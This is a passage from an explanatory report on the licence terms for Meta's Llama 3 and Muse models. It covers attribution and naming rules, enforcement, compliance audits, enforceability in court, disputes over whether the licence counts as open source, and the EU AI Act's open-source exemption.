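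The new limit may also treat growth differently. As Riley described it, a hosting company needs an agreement once it has passed $20 million over a 12-month period, with no mention of a fixed release date. If there is no such date, a small host could start without Meta's permission and need it later, which is how many people wrongly read the Llama 3 clause.

Meta kept the badge in some form. Riley gave the required phrase as "Built with Muse Spark Open", and Lambert as "Built with Muse". Neither mentioned a rule requiring new models to have "Muse" in their names. But Lambert reported that the terms extend to derivatives and outputs, and found it unclear whether developers can safely use the model to produce synthetic data. Anyone who plans to train another model on such data and release it would need to check the licence for a naming rule first.

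Meta's strongest models have no such public licence, because Meta does not release their weights. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it launched a more capable model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing both safety and capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

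## Compliance, enforcement and the dispute over open source

Under section 6 of the Llama 3 licence, Meta may end the agreement if the licensee breaches "any term or condition". The licensee must then stop using the Llama Materials and delete them. Section 6 does not require Meta to send a warning first or allow a cure period, which is time to fix a breach before losing the licence. On paper, a company could lose a product built on Llama 3 because it omitted the required attribution badge. By contrast, version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a common software licence, restores first-time violators' rights if they fix the problem within 30 days of a notice.

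Meta may terminate the Llama 3 licence if a licensee breaches it, but the licence ends automatically only if the licensee files an infringement suit. After termination, Section 6 requires the licensee to delete the Llama Materials. The section does not mention derivative models, but the Llama Materials include any portion of Llama 3, and a fine-tuned file is still mostly Meta's weights, so the licensee would probably have to delete its fine-tunes as well. People who had already received the model from that licensee would keep their rights, since each has a separate agreement with Meta.

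If a licensee ignored the termination, Meta could sue in California, but it would first have to learn of the breach. The Acceptable Use Policy gives an email address for reporting violations of the policy and "unlicensed uses of Meta Llama 3". Anyone can see that a website lacks the required attribution, but training a rival model on Llama 3's outputs is harder to detect because it happens in private.

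### Enforcement so far

The best evidence that Meta has not enforced the badge or the naming rule in court is a December 2024 paper, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). It reported that no developer of AI models had yet sought money or a court order over a breach of its terms. The only enforcement Henderson and Lemley knew of was the suspension of some user accounts, which does not stop anyone from running a model they have already downloaded. Their finding is now two years old and would not cover a private letter from Meta's lawyers.

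Users and websites have done some of the policing instead. A Hugging Face user, not Meta, got Fireworks AI to rename FireFunction v2. Hugging Face has also removed a model over a licence breach, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). The model imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and one of the components used to make it had a custom licence that ruled out political uses. Hugging Face could likewise remove a misnamed Llama 3 derivative without going to court.

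### What the licence audits measured

A team at Queen's University in Canada has published the largest audits of whether developers follow model licences. The first, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers licence data on 1.6 million models. The team then studied how projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, used the popular ones. They searched Python code for the names of 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and checked that the code loaded the model. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 projects, so the team traced far fewer models into software than the headline figure of 1.6 million suggests.

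The team compared each model's licence with the licence of the project that used it. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568, or 35.5%, broke the model's licence under the team's rules. Nearly all the violations were in projects with a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which require little beyond credit. Projects were least likely to keep machine-learning licences, the category for licences with conditions specific to AI. Only 0.4% of the projects using models under these licences kept a licence of that kind.

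These results depend heavily on the compatibility rules used. When the team applied the European Commission's rules for ordinary software licences to the same data, the violation rate was 3.2%. The team's own rules also require a project to include the terms of any machine-learning licence that covers its model, even if the project's code has a different licence.

That requirement fits Llama 3 badly. A typical project contains no weights and downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs the program, so its author probably does not have to include Meta's agreement and can put an MIT licence on the code. The author may well have to display the badge, but the audit did not check for badges. It would count a project with an MIT licence and a correct badge as a violation, and could pass one that included Meta's licence but had no badge.

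The second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model to an application. Among chains with a known licence at every stage, machine-learning licences, a category that explicitly includes the Llama licence, were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The rise from 0.4% to 4.2% does not show that compliance improved, because the second sample included only models whose developers list their training data on Hugging Face, about 7% of the total. Meta has not disclosed Llama 3's training data, so the sample probably left out Meta's own releases, though it may have included other people's fine-tunes.

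Neither audit gives a separate figure for Llama. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) comes closer. It compares licence labels across 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models on Hugging Face and finds that the label changed in 15% of them. The study arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of these changes, and the Llama 3 licence came before both MIT and Apache 2.0. Changes between the Llama 3 label and either of these permissive licences were therefore probably mostly towards the permissive one. The study does not give the share of Llama 3 derivatives that lost the label.

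Relabelling a derivative is a more serious problem than putting an MIT licence on an app's code, because the derivative contains Meta's weights, which its developer has no right to offer under Apache 2.0. But 85% of the pairs kept their label, so people who publish models seem to preserve licences far more often than people who build applications.

A licence label is an entry in a model's or project's metadata, and its presence or absence doesn't show whether the developer displays the badge or follows the naming rule. Measuring use of the badge would be laborious because the licence allows it in so many places. The naming rule would be much easier to study, because a researcher could list the public models listed as derived from Llama 3 and count how many have names that begin with "Llama 3".

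*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a third audit by the Queen's team, provides the closest measurement of attribution, though it covered only permissive licences. Among applications using models that came with a full licence and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Developers evidently neglect credit even when a licence asks for little else, so Meta's unusual terms are probably not the main reason they skip it.

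The only direct judgement on compliance with the badge requirement comes from an observer, Lambert, who wrote in October 2026 that "almost no one complies" with requirements such as "Built with Llama". He follows open-weight models closely, but he has long criticised licences of this kind and gave no count. The audits make his claim plausible but don't confirm it. He also expected many companies to ignore the terms of Meta's newer Muse licence, and Meta to pursue only "egregious violations".

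### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Doubts about whether Meta would win may partly explain the lack of enforcement. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights or outputs. A court could regard weights as purely functional, like a procedure, which copyright does not cover. It would then be unclear whether a company has anything to license. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) raises the same doubt about restrictions on open-weight models. In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found no settled precedent and considered protection unlikely because copyright requires a human author.

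Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on the licence as a contract. Henderson and Lemley see two main weaknesses in this. Federal copyright law can override state contract law, and some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright leaves free. A contract also binds only the people who agree to it, so if a licensee posts Llama 3's outputs online and a stranger trains a model on them, the licence does not bind the stranger.

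Henderson and Lemley think that terms against competition are even harder to enforce than terms against harmful use, because antitrust law and other public policies may also defeat them. This makes the output restriction the most doubtful clause in the Llama 3 license. Their argument applies less directly to the badge and the naming rule, which require credit rather than forbid a use. But Meta would still need a valid copyright or a binding contract to enforce them.

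They would not regret courts striking down many of these terms, which they think hold back honest research and competition. They accept that developers would then have fewer ways to stop harmful uses, and they would prefer legislators to ban those uses directly. Ignoring the Llama 3 licence is still risky, because the law is uncertain and a small company could run out of money before a court settled the question.

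### Is Llama 3 open source?

Many organisations take "open source" to mean that they can use software for any purpose without asking its owner. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the best-known definition of the term. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it objected to two parts of the Llama 2 licence, both of which Meta kept for Llama 3. The user threshold conflicts with point 5 of the definition, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The Acceptable Use Policy conflicts with point 6, which forbids limits on what people use the software for.

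Critics of the policy argue that nobody knows in advance which uses will turn out to be valuable. The ban on operating critical infrastructure, for example, applies however careful the operator is. Meta states in its FAQ that the policy forbids an electric company from using Llama to help manage a city's grid. The Open Source Initiative objected even to the requirement to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust. It also argued that a licence that keeps competitors from using Llama is not open source, though it did not dispute Meta's wish to exclude them.

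The Open Source Initiative reached the same verdict on the later licences in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It agreed with the Free Software Foundation, which had reviewed the Llama 3.1 licence and, as Slashdot's *FSF* reported, told people not to use it. One of its new complaints, that newer licences shut out people in the European Union, does not apply to the April 2024 text. According to Meta's FAQ, that restriction is in the policies for Llama 3.2 and later, and covers only multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text.

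Neither article discusses the badge, the naming rule or the output restriction. mrfakename's April 2024 request covered all three and the user threshold. Another Hugging Face user suggested the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which the developers of the Phi and Mistral models had chosen.

Of those three clauses, the output restriction conflicts most clearly with the definition, since training a rival model is a purpose like any other. The badge might be acceptable on its own, because the Open Source Initiative has approved the Common Public Attribution License, which lets a developer require on-screen credit. It is less clear whether the naming rule fits the definition, which lets a licence require modified versions to have a different name so that people can tell them from the original, while Meta requires them to share the original's name.

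Meta promoted Llama 3 as open source, but when asked in its FAQ whether Llama models are open source, it doesn't answer yes or no and says instead that they have a "bespoke commercial license".

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warns that naming and marketing conditions like those in the Llama 3.1 licence can make it harder to redistribute a model or build it into public digital services. A different licence would not have satisfied every critic. The European Open Source AI Index also marks Llama 3 down because Meta did not document the training data and released very little code.

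### Which terms protect against misuse

Meta has defended its terms as a balance between open access and protection against misuse. It made a similar argument to the US government in March 2024, when it cited the Llama 2 policy's ban on certain high-risk uses. The table compares Meta's defence with the main clauses of the Llama 3 licence.

| Clause | Help against misuse | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
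| Acceptable Use Policy | Direct: bans specific harmful uses | Safety |
| Copy of the agreement | Some: tells new users about the bans | Safety and legal notice |
| Badge | Slight: tells people which model an app uses | Branding |
| Naming rule | Slight: makes a model's origin easier to trace | Branding |
| Output restriction | Little or none | Competition |
| User threshold | None: smaller companies can misuse the model too | Competition and revenue |

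The naming rule is the license term most likely to have an unstated safety benefit. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in Llama 3, they could use the names to find other models that might share it. But Hugging Face already lets developers record a model's parent in its metadata, which would serve the same purpose without putting Meta's brand on every model.

Meta's conduct suggests that the output restriction was not a safety measure. The company dropped it after three months, for a model far larger than any the restriction had covered, but kept the Acceptable Use Policy.

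Meta's defence is therefore sound for the acceptable use policy but weak for most of the other terms. Meta and the Open Source Initiative really do disagree about the policy, because any licence that bans harmful uses fails point 6 of the Open Source Definition, however sensible the bans. Meta could have removed the user threshold and the output restriction without giving up protection against misuse, but the licence would still not have been open source.

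### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of some free and open-source models from part of its paperwork. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list user thresholds among the restrictions that disqualify a licence. They give the example of a licence that requires "additional licensing if monthly active users exceed a certain number", which is almost exactly what section 2 of the Llama 3 licence requires.

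Other terms could also conflict with the European Commission's criteria for open-source licenses. The Commission accepts attribution requirements, so the badge is probably harmless, but it allows few other limits on use, and the output restriction is not one of them. It also treats a demand for personal data as a form of payment unless the data is used only for the model's security. Meta requires users to share their contact information on its Hugging Face download page. The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative on safety terms and permits proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to the public, so parts of the Acceptable Use Policy might qualify.

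The exemption matters for Llama 3 because of the models' size. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the exemption is not available under any licence. At a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text, training on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations for the smaller Llama 3 model and 6 × 10²⁴ for the larger, so both fall between the limits. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds the upper limit.

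Without the open-source exemption, Meta must keep technical documentation on Llama 3 for the authorities and give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, which should be easy for Meta because it has an Irish subsidiary. Even with the exemption, Meta would have to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because those duties also apply to open-source models.

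Meta has until 2 August 2027 to bring Llama 3 into compliance, as with any model released before August 2025. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and their example is so close to section 2 of the license that Meta would find it hard to dispute.

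Meta also declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. Meta will therefore have to show another way that it meets its obligations, and the Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

The lost exemption poses little risk to most licensees. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 3 generally takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which very few could afford. European companies that build on Llama 3 may even benefit, because Meta will owe them documentation that an exempt provider could withhold.
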